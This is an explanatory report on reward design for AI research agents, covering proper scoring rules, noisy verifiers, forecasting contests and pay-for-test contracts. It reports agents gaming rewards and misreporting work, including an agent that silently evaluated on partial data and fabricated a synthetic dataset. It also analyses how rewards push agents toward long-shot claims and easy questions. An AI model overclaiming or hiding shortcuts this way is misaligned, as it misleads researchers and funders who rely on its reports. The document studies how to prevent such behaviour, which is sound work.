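# Rewarding bold discoveries without encouraging long-shot claims in AI research agents

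## What a research agent is paid for, and two ways it can go wrong

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of scientific research, from forming a hypothesis to running experiments, analyzing results and writing a report, with little human help. Most combine a large language model with several other components. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists literature search, tools for running code, a shared memory, several copies of the model in different roles (usually including a critic) and, in a minority of systems, laboratory hardware.

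The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI with university partners, carries out every stage of machine-learning research. It proposes ideas, discards those that too closely resemble existing papers, writes and runs the code, drafts a manuscript and reviews it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that one of three manuscripts submitted to a conference workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Other agents stop earlier. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three existing drugs for a Stanford researcher to try against liver fibrosis. Two blocked the scarring in assays on human liver cells, while neither of the researcher's own two picks showed any benefit.

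Developers mark a research agent's good work with a reward, a number that training or selection pushes upward. "Payment" below means the same thing. People want science partly for discoveries that nobody expected, but rewarding unexpected results can also reward errors, because a result can be unexpected because it is wrong. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution can drift toward the safe and the known, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong.

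### Where the reward enters

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to one prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) applies this to research ideas. Software retrieves related papers, measures how much the proposed idea differs from them in meaning, and converts the difference into an innovation score from 0 to 10. The model earns one reward for correct formatting and another for an idea that scores above 5, and neither depends on whether the idea is true.

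Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, reward something closer to reputation. They trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The judge then compared a second model's ideas with one another, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. This rewards expected influence, and influential papers are sometimes wrong. Any scorer of this kind is also open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the designers wanted. *Debate as Reward* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty in training models to generate ideas, because a model can learn to produce the superficial marks of quality without the substance.

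A reward can also steer a project while the model stays fixed. Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a very simple example. The agent edits training code, trains briefly, and keeps the edit only if the metric improves. Such loops tend to settle into small refinements of the current best configuration, according to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026). Some pressure toward novelty can help. The system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests each one statistically. When its developers removed the instruction to seek novelty, it kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns and found 40–45% fewer significant hypotheses.

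A research agent also chooses which results to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined this step in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Each system chose from sets of five candidate studies with a clear ranking from best to worst. The scores on the test data were then inverted, while the training and validation scores stayed the same. Machine-learning researchers hold test data back for a single final check, so a sound selector would ignore the test scores. The AI Scientist never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the inversion, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems ran on models that are now old, and a stronger model might have avoided this mistake, but the fault lay partly in a design that showed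 the selector the test scores.

People do some of the selecting too. Lu and colleagues filtered The AI Scientist's outputs by hand at each stage before submitting their three manuscripts. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went the other way, freezing a system and reporting all five of its consecutive runs. Of the 24 working systems in a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous Research Agents*, 16 disclose how they selected their results. (The figure is rough: a second coder, working from abstracts, agreed with only 60% of the labels on this point.)

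All of these rewards depend on a verifier to decide whether a claim passes. The verifier can be a proof checker, a benchmark, a statistical test, a replication, or a human or AI judge. Verifiers differ enormously in how fast they work and how conclusive their results are. A proof assistant checks a theorem within seconds, as Bisht and colleagues point out, while an attempt to synthesise a new material can take months and yields a result that still needs interpretation. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that feed results back into the next step of research. Only one, a 2020 materials platform that predates language-model agents, uses an outside measurement to choose the next experiment. Seven of the others use an internal metric, a task or benchmark score, or an automated reviewer, so the agent's progress is judged by the same score it is trying to raise.

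### A bet is different from a claim

Suppose, in an invented example with invented numbers, that an agent proposes that a cheap gout drug slows a rare muscle-wasting disease. A panel of specialists gives the idea a 2% chance. This is the claim's baseline probability, meaning how likely it looked before the agent's work according to a stated reference such as a panel, a prediction market or a model. An assay on muscle cells costs $20,000. It detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The agent plans to run the assay once and, if the result is positive, repeat it on fresh cells. A working treatment would be worth $10 million.

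This is a long-shot bet, a research project with a small chance of a large result. It will almost certainly fail, but it is still a good use of the money. The chance that the drug works and passes both assays is about 1.3% (2% × 80% × 80%), which makes the expected payoff $128,000, against an average cost of about $21,000. An agent that states these figures in its proposal misleads nobody. If the assay comes back negative, the agent reports that, so other laboratories can spend their money elsewhere.

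Suppose the first assay comes back positive, raising the probability that the drug works from 2% to about 25%. The agent could report that probability and recommend repeating the assay, or it could announce that a gout drug slows muscle wasting. The bet and the data are the same in both cases, but the announcement is a long-shot claim, meaning a claim presented as a finding even though the agent's own evidence leaves it improbable.

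The cautious report contains the same lead as the announcement and also states the odds that it is right, which are one in four. A funder with fifty leads and money for five needs those odds to choose among them. The announcement might win the drug attention that the cautious report would not, but it leaves out the odds and adds no useful information.

If the repeat is positive too, the probability reaches about 84%, and the agent now has a bold claim, meaning one with a low baseline probability that the agent's evidence makes probable. Bold claims are worth rewarding, but the agent can still overclaim by reporting more certainty, generality, novelty or completed work than the evidence supports. An agent that moved from "slows wasting in cells" to "treats the disease" would be overclaiming generality even at 84%. Real agents have overstated their completed work. Luo and colleagues inspected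 one run in which Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the dataset it had received, and another in which it made up a synthetic dataset to save time, and neither run's paper mentioned this.

Working scientists can answer the two questions separately when asked. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from researchers on AI-generated hypotheses derived from their own papers, with separate scores for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue. Willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on its probability of being true (a coefficient of 0.31, against 0.12 for novelty). Scientists' preference for ideas that are likely to be true is a fair reason to want some reward for boldness.

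### Three ways to pay

A novelty reward gives an agent credit for a result or idea because a judge finds it new or unexpected. The quality of the reward depends on the judge. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rated AI-generated hypotheses as markedly more novel than the scientists' own, but the experts' ratings did not support this.

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probability it states, and is designed so that the forecaster scores best on average by stating what it actually believes. The two most common are the Brier score, based on squared error, and the log score, based on the logarithm of the stated probability. Both favour calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. For example, about a quarter of the claims an agent puts at 25% should turn out true.

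Information-gain credit is payment for how far evidence moves a probability distribution, a distance that statisticians measure with a quantity called Kullback-Leibler divergence. Taking the gout drug from 2% to 84% would earn far more than taking a near-certainty from 95% to 99%. (When the distribution is an observer's belief before and after seeing a result, the same quantity goes by the name of Bayesian surprise.)

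### Why bolder hypotheses need stronger tests

Many people are surprised that a positive result raises the probability from 2% to only 25%, since the assay gives a false alarm just 5% of the time. The probability stays this low because of the base rate, the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with. The medical researcher John Ioannidis made this point famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), which calculates the share of positive findings that are true from the base rate and the test's error rates. For example, a researcher might check 1,000 hypotheses using a test with 80% power, meaning that it detects 80% of real effects, and a 5% false-positive rate.

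| Share of hypotheses that are true | True positives | False positives | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 94% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 14% |

The test is the same in every row, but as true hypotheses become rarer, it produces fewer true positives and more false positives. If *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power, the share of positive results that are true is (1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α).

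Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a version that is easy to remember. The odds after a positive result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of power to the false-positive rate. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the multiplier is 16. The gout drug began at odds of 2 to 98. One positive assay raises the odds to about 0.33, a probability of 25%, and a second raises them to about 5.2, or 84%. The second multiplication is valid only if the two assays' errors are independent, which is why the second assay uses fresh cells.

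The multiplier is also valid only if the agent ran one analysis and reported it. Specification search, or p-hacking, means trying several defensible analyses and reporting the one with the wanted result. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that the strength of evidence depends almost entirely on how often a false claim would look convincing, and that with generative AI, extra tries take almost no effort. By their formula for repeated tries, twenty independent analyses with a 5% false-positive rate each give a false hypothesis a 64% chance of producing at least one positive. The multiplier then drops from 16 to less than 1.6, and the "positive" assay raises the probability that the gout drug works from 2% to about 3%.

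Ioannidis's title claim, that most published findings are false, is more contested than the arithmetic behind it. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many would suspect, but objected that his model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations work with any significance threshold, so a result that meets a stricter one can count for more. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, although real effects vary in size. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces this framework to the interpretation of clinical diagnostic tests. These objections do not make a weak test of an unlikely hypothesis more reliable.

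A stronger test makes a positive result for an unlikely hypothesis more credible, and replication is one way to strengthen a test. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, show that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. With the numbers in the table, if a hypothesis starts with a 1% chance of being true, a second independent positive result raises that chance from 14% to 72%, and a third raises it to 98%. Bolder hypotheses therefore need stronger tests, but the arithmetic gives no reason to avoid them (the gout drug was worth testing at 2%). It also doesn't establish whether any particular reward makes an agent overclaim.

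### The evidence to come

That last question needs evidence about agents, and the available kinds differ in what they can establish. Researchers can use incentive theory to work out what an agent that maximises a given reward would report. They can prove that long-shot claims increase an agent's expected reward under a particular rule, but not that any trained model has learned to exploit that rule. In experiments, they can change the reward in training, or the rule for choosing the next hypothesis during a search, and hold everything else fixed. This can show that the change in incentives caused a change in behaviour, at least for the models and tasks they tried.

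Tests of how agents analyse data, especially data whose right answer the researchers already know, measure how often the analysis goes wrong. They are less useful for identifying which reward, if any, produced the habit. Audits of automated research examine finished work from systems whose rewards the auditors did not control, and they depend heavily on access to the logs and code. When Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for methodological flaws, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Human science has by far the longest record, with decades of careers that depended on striking results and of attempts to repair the damage. But a scientific career rewards a person over years and through reputation, which is very different from a score in a training run.

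## Theory: when a long-shot claim pays

Suppose an agent can announce a finding or stay silent, and silence earns nothing. If it announces the finding, it receives a reward *R* if a later check confirms it and a penalty *L* if the check refutes it. If the agent gives the finding a probability *p*, announcing it is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds the claiming threshold, *L*/(*R* + *L*). When the reward and the penalty are equal, the threshold is 50%. A funder who wants to hear only claims that are at least 90% likely has to make the penalty nine times the reward.

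With no penalty for being wrong, the threshold is zero and every claim has a positive expected reward. After one positive assay, the gout drug has a 25% chance of working, so with a reward of 1, announcing that it works has an expected reward of 0.25. Before any assay, the expected reward would be 0.02, and an agent that maximises its reward would still make the announcement.

This arithmetic assumes the check makes no errors. A verifier like the assay, which passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, has a 0.05 + 0.75*p* chance of passing a claim that is true with probability *p*. The agent now compares the threshold with the claim's chance of passing rather than its chance of being true. Even a claim the agent knows is false passes one time in twenty, so the agent gains on average by making it unless the penalty is at least a nineteenth of the reward.

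### A surprise bonus and a verifier that errs

Now the reward depends on how surprising the finding is. A natural choice is −ln *b*, where *b* is the claim's baseline probability and ln is the natural logarithm. A confirmed claim then earns 1.6 if its baseline is 20% and 13.8 if its baseline is one in a million. A claim that fails the check earns no reward and carries no penalty.

An agent that knows nothing beyond the baseline makes claims that are true exactly as often as the baseline implies. Ideally, it would earn very little by making long-shot claims.

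| Baseline probability | Bonus if the claim passes | Average pay, perfect verifier | Chance of passing, noisy verifier | Average pay, noisy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.32 | 20% | 0.32 |
| One in a thousand | 6.91 | 0.007 | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 0.00001 | 5.0% | 0.69 |

With a perfect verifier, the chance of passing shrinks much faster than the bonus grows, so wild claims earn almost nothing. The noisy verifier passes 5% of false claims, however absurd, so the chance of passing never drops below 5%. Because the bonus has no ceiling, the expected bonus then grows without limit as claims become less likely to be true. At a baseline of one in a million, only about one passing claim in 62,500 is true, so nearly all the money goes to false claims that the verifier passed by mistake.

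The growth is slow, because squaring the baseline only doubles the bonus. The average reward dips to 0.25 for claims with a baseline near 2.5% before it starts to climb. But an agent can easily make a claim less probable by adding details. It could say that the gout drug slows wasting only in women over sixty, only at one dose and only through one named protein. Each detail lowers the baseline, and if the verifier still checks only whether treated cells waste more slowly, the claim passes as often as before.

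A penalty of 1 for each refuted claim keeps the ignorant agent silent unless the baseline is about one in 180 million or lower, but an agent with some evidence is harder to restrain. The bonus lowers the claiming threshold most for the claims that initially looked least likely. With this penalty and a perfect verifier, the threshold is 59% for a claim with a 50% baseline and only 20% for one with a 2% baseline. Announcing that the gout drug works, at a probability of 25%, would therefore raise the agent's expected reward.

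Better verification helps more. If a claim has to pass two independent checks, the false-positive rate falls to 0.25%, and the ignorant agent's average reward at a baseline of one in a million drops from 0.69 to about 0.035. The reward still has no upper limit in principle, but an agent would need an extremely small baseline to exploit that. Another fix, covered in the next section, is to base the reward on the probability the agent states.

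### Contests

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when each forecaster's reward is her own score, but it can fail to do so when only the highest score wins a prize. A developer who runs many agents and keeps the one with the best record has set up that kind of contest.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she gives a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever it happens, which she gives an 80% chance. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning, but lowers her expected score from 0.84 to about 0.82 on a version of the Brier score where 1 is perfect.

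*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. It shows that they should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

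Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict a college basketball tournament. He later said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding more events to a contest does not always remove the incentive to misreport, although the incentive can shift from exaggeration to caution. A forecaster who is far ahead protects her lead by moving her reports toward her rivals'. In one case, she knows that the likelier outcome of every event has a 90% chance, while her rivals can only say 50%. With 32 or more events, she does better by reporting 70% than by reporting anything close to 90%. Weak forecasters have the opposite incentive, because they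 need to take risks to catch up. This suggests that the research agents with the weakest findings benefit most from overclaiming.

Witkowski and colleagues also proved that no deterministic contest can make honesty strictly the best policy. In the simplest case, with one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, any report must win always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Because there are infinitely many possible reports but only four patterns of winning, different reports must share a pattern, and a forecaster gains nothing by picking the honest one among them. The proof shows that some forecasters will have no reason to be exact, but it doesn't show that they would gain by lying.

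They fix this with a lottery in which each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organiser then raises or lowers each forecaster's chance by 1/*n* times the gap between her score and the average score of the others. A forecaster cannot influence her rivals' scores, so she can improve her odds only by raising her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. In the example of 0.8 against 0.9, the first forecaster estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

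The lottery often picks the wrong winner, because the best forecaster's chance of winning can never exceed 2/*n*, or 2% in a field of 100. The organiser can instead hold a separate lottery for each of many independent events and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough events this nearly always finds the best forecaster, but the original guarantee required on the order of a million events for 100 forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the required number grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, rather than *n*² log *n* as in the original bound. An ordinary contest would need only about log *n* events if everyone were honest. Frongillo and colleagues also designed a noisier way of choosing the winner that matches the log *n* rate, but reports are then only approximately honest.

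In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and they think the randomness is an important reason. They attribute the original problem to noise in the outcomes. A forecaster who says 6% about an event whose true probability is 5% looks badly wrong if the event happens. They prove that, under a broad range of conditions, a deterministic contest that scored reports against the true probability could make honesty each forecaster's best response to honest rivals. Nobody can observe the true probability, so their method estimates it from the forecasts of the most accurate competitors. Its incentives are harder to analyse than the lottery's.

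### Losses that stop at zero

Penalties restrain an agent only if it bears them. Economists say someone has limited liability when their losses can't exceed a fixed amount. Hedge-fund managers, for example, typically take a share of the gains but don't refund a share of the losses.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can exploit this. He puts the fund in an ordinary asset and sells options that amount to insurance against an unlikely event. The premiums raise his returns, but the fund is wiped out if the event happens. This lets him multiply an ordinary year's return by any factor *x* with a probability of at least 1/*x*. For example, he could beat the market by 10% a year for five years with a probability of at least 62% (1/1.1⁵). His investors gain nothing on average, but his fee never goes below zero, so for each dollar of expected return he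 collects at least as much as a manager who can really deliver the 10%.

The final version of the paper, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or clawing them back does not eliminate the gaming unless investors can see the managers' positions and strategies. Even outright penalties leave unskilled managers with a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled ones.

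The manager usually wins a little and occasionally loses everything, while an agent making long-shot claims usually wins nothing and occasionally wins a lot. Both gambles depend on someone else absorbing the losses. A developer can remove the limit on the agent's losses more easily than an investor can remove the limit on the manager's, because a training reward is only a number and can be set as far below zero as the developer likes. Timing is harder to fix, because a replication that fails two years after training ends cannot change how the agent was trained. Foster and Young's demand for transparency also applies to research agents, where it means access to logs and code.

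### Judging only the hits

People who check claims can create the same problem by looking only at dramatic outcomes. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it and paid less attention to how often they had predicted crises that never came. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy.

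They showed this in a simulation. One forecaster knew everything knowable in advance about a random quantity. Another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions, a huge error for a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. The ranking also reversed under the log score, a proper scoring rule, when they applied it only to those cases.

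Selecting cases by outcome changes which report scores best. If the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on what happened, the best report is the forecaster's belief multiplied by the same weight and rescaled to add up to one, instead of the belief itself. When the weight is zero for ordinary outcomes, the best report puts all its probability on extreme ones. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that when a predicted extreme fails to occur, nobody evaluates the forecast, so exaggerating does the forecaster no harm.

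In a hypothetical example, two research agents assess 100 drugs, of which two work. A cautious agent gives every drug a 2% chance of working, and a reckless one gives every drug 99%. If the laboratory scores only the two successes, the cautious agent's average squared error is 0.96 and the reckless agent's is 0.0001. Over all 100 drugs, the figures are about 0.02 and 0.96. A laboratory that publishes only the successes and judges its agents by them would therefore favor the reckless one.

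Lerch and colleagues found that the effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the good forecaster's information was strong enough, she scored better even on the extreme cases. Early-stage research is rarely that predictable. A laboratory can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by examining every claim that an agent rated above 90%, as long as it includes the claims that failed. Some proper scores also give extra weight to extremes without rewarding exaggeration.

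### Making the claimant pay for the test

All of these problems get worse when making a claim is free. Economists and statisticians have studied what happens when the claimant has to pay for the test. In Tetenov (2016), *An economic theory of statistical testing*, a company knows whether its drug works, the regulator does not, and the company must fund a trial to win approval. Tetenov shows that the regulator can keep out every company with a bad drug by setting the test's false-positive rate to the cost of the trial divided by the company's benefit from approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, that rate is about 15%, much looser than the customary 5%.

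A false claim loses money on average only when the test costs the claimant more than the prize times the test's false-positive rate. If the prize is 100 and the test passes 5% of false claims, a false claim wins 5 on average. When the test costs 10, a claimant who knows the claim is false expects to lose 5 by entering and stays away. When it costs 2, the same claimant expects to gain 3 and enters.

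*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same numbers to show how a fixed standard can fail as prizes grow. A trial costs $10 million, and approval brings either $100 million or $1 billion. At the smaller prize, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average, so it does not apply. At the larger prize, it would gain $40 million. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones twenty to one, 56% of the drugs approved at the larger prize are useless. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% makes the useless drugs unprofitable again.

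Screening is less strict about claims that are merely unlikely. For the prize of 100 and the 5% test with 80% power, the table gives the probability of being true above which a claim is profitable to enter. The last column gives the share of passing claims that would be true if every claim entered had exactly that probability.

| Cost of the test | Entering pays above | Share of passing claims that are true |
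|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 40 | 47% | 93% |

A cost of 10 keeps out claims known to be false but lets in many long-shot bets, which is arguably what a research funder wants. A cost of 40 makes the claims that pass far more reliable but also discourages good bets.

The same condition applies to the surprise bonus. At a baseline of one in a million, the ignorant agent earned 0.69 per claim, so a test that costs more than 0.69 would deter it from making claims. Bates and colleagues generalise the condition to payments that rise with the strength of the evidence. A schedule meets the condition if a false claim's average payment, over all the results the test might give, is no more than the cost of the test. Statisticians call such a schedule, divided by the cost, an e-value.

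The funder needs a tighter rule when an agent can keep collecting data and stop once the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses a running measure of evidence. If a claim is false, this measure has at most a 1 in *a* chance of ever reaching level *a*. The funder can then offer payments at several evidence levels, as long as the payments, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 10, for example, the funder could pay 100 when the evidence reaches 20 and another 500 when it reaches 100, since 100/20 and 500/100 add up to 10. An agent with a false claim then cannot profit on average, no matter when it stops.

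These contracts deter worthless entrants, but those who enter may still exaggerate. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) considers a developer who states the size of an effect before the experiment and is paid according to the likelihood ratio, a standard measure of how much better the data fit the stated effect than no effect. If there is no effect, the developer makes no profit on average. If there is one, claiming a larger effect always raises the expected payment. For example, when the true effect is half a standard deviation, a developer expects 1.28 times the entry cost for reporting it honestly and 4.48 times the cost for claiming three standard deviations. Ramdas constructs other payment rules under which the true effect is the single best report.

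### Does a trained model fit the theory?

Tetenov's argument assumes that claimants gain from approval even when their idea is bad, know something about its quality that the regulator does not, and pay for the data in advance (abstract for Tetenov 2012, *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*).

A research agent whose reward depends on a verifier meets the first assumption, but it is less certain that it meets the second. A model that has run an analysis twenty ways and reported one has information that the verifier lacks, but it may not have a good estimate of the probability that its claim is true. Without that estimate, it can't hold back the claims that are likely to be false.

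The third assumption fails by default, because the developer pays for the computing. Unless the developer subtracts the cost of each test from the reward, tests are free to the agent and always worth running. Even if the developer subtracts it, the cost may be tiny. If a simulated experiment costs 1 cent and success is worth $100, the false-positive rate has to be below 1 in 10,000 for testing a false hypothesis to lose money. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) reaches a related conclusion about testing many hypotheses at once. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, the tests need no correction, but if one fixed cost covers them all, each test must be stricter. Suppose an agent pays 10 once to test 20 false hypotheses, each with a prize of 100. At a 5% false-positive rate it expects to win 100, and the rate would have to fall to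 0.5% for it to only break even.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes that Tetenov considered risk-neutral agents, who care only about average profit. Bates and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds for cautious agents, although some with good ideas may choose not to take part. It can fail for agents that like risk. An agent competing for a single top place may accept a loss on average for a small chance of a spectacular result. Training that rewards only the best of many attempts, which a later section covers, could produce a similar preference.

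Reinforcement learning usually aims to raise average reward, so its objective is close to risk-neutral. But the trained model does not necessarily calculate expected payoffs. It can learn to make long-shot claims because they scored well in training, without any intention to deceive. Foster and Young make the same point about fund managers, whose investors lose the money whether the managers are con artists or sincerely believe in their own talent.

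Training can also reinforce only what the model tries. With a 5% false-positive rate, a batch of eight false claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one that passes, so a false claim will be rewarded early in training. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, this might never happen during the run, even if the bonus is large enough to make false claims worthwhile in expectation.

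## Theory: paying for information gained

The surprise bonus fails because an agent gets the same reward whether it is nearly sure of a claim or only guessing. A developer can instead ask the agent how likely the claim is to pass a check, and base the reward on its answer. The reward must be set so that the agent does best by stating its real belief.

Some obvious payment rules reward an agent for overstating its confidence. Suppose an agent believes a claim has a 60% chance of passing, and its payment equals the probability it reported for whatever happens. Reporting 60% earns 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but reporting 100% earns 0.60. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists this linear score among the flawed rules still in common use.

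A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters couldn't exploit by misreporting their beliefs, in 1950. John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

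For the Brier score, let *p* be the agent's belief that the claim will pass and *r* the probability it reports. Its loss is (1 − *r*)² if the claim passes and *r*² if it fails. The expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *p*.

The log score is ln *r* if the claim passes and ln(1 − *r*) if it fails, so the expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope, *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the score peaks at honesty. Any other report costs the agent, on average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its belief and its report:

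KL(*p*, *r*) = *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

This is never negative and is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

### Honest answers to easy questions

Honest reporting makes the first term of the Brier loss zero, but the second term, *p*(1 − *p*), remains and depends on the question. The table shows the expected Brier loss for an honest, perfectly calibrated agent.

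| Agent's belief | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The agent is equally honest in every row, but its Brier loss at 60% is 24 times its loss at 99%. If it can choose its own questions, it will score best by predicting that untreated muscle cells will keep wasting, and it will avoid questions about the gout drug.

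*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how strong this incentive is. A forecaster whose average Brier loss is 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen her average, because her loss on that question will exceed 0.09 even under the more favorable outcome.

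*A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good human forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones. But a training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, and choosing easy questions raises an accuracy score. An accuracy score also gives no credit for asking a good question. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022), a proposal for scoring scientists' predictions, therefore keeps the accuracy score separate from the reward points. The points are also meant to encourage agreement about results, a wide range of viewpoints, and clear questions that could settle a debate.

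### Subtracting the baseline

Research agents are useful partly because they find their own questions. Instead of assigning questions, a developer could reward only improvement on what people already believed. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome to a score never changes which report is best. The log score of a fixed baseline probability *b* depends only on the outcome, so the developer can subtract it from the log score of the agent's report *r*. The agent then receives ln(*r*/*b*) if the claim passes and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*)) if it fails.

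Because ln(*r*/*b*) = ln(*p*/*b*) − ln(*p*/*r*), and the same holds for the failure term, the expected payment splits into two parts:

*p* ln(*r*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*)) = KL(*p*, *b*) − KL(*p*, *r*).

The first part measures how far the agent's belief is from the baseline, and the agent's report doesn't affect it. The second part is the penalty for misreporting. An honest agent incurs no penalty, so its reward is exactly the information it added. *When should an expert make a prediction?* (2016) also gives this result.

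For a claim with a baseline of 5% and a check that makes no errors, an agent that reports 60% gains 2.48 nats if the claim passes and loses 0.86 if it fails.

| Agent's belief | Report | Average payment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.14 |
| 60% | 99% | −0.03 |
| 5% | 60% | −0.70 |
| Any | 5% | 0 |

Overclaiming at 99% cancels the entire reward the agent would have received for a real discovery. An agent with no information loses 0.70 if it pretends to have made a discovery and scores zero if it repeats the baseline. Easy questions also add little or nothing to the score. An agent that is 99% sure of something everyone already puts at 99% scores zero, and moving from a baseline of 95% to 99% scores only 0.025.

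Small changes to the formula can remove the incentive to report honestly. One is to reward the stated change in belief, KL(*r*, *b*), without waiting for the check. With a baseline of 5%, the agent could then report 99% and immediately receive 2.91 nats, whatever it believed. Another is to divide by the baseline's score instead of subtracting it. *Forecasting* notes that the resulting "skill score", a percentage improvement over a baseline, isn't proper. A 5% baseline has a Brier loss of 0.9025 when a claim passes and 0.0025 when it fails. If the developer calculates the skill score separately for each claim, errors on failed claims therefore count 361 times as much as errors on claims that pass, and an agent that believed 60% would do best to report about 0.4%.

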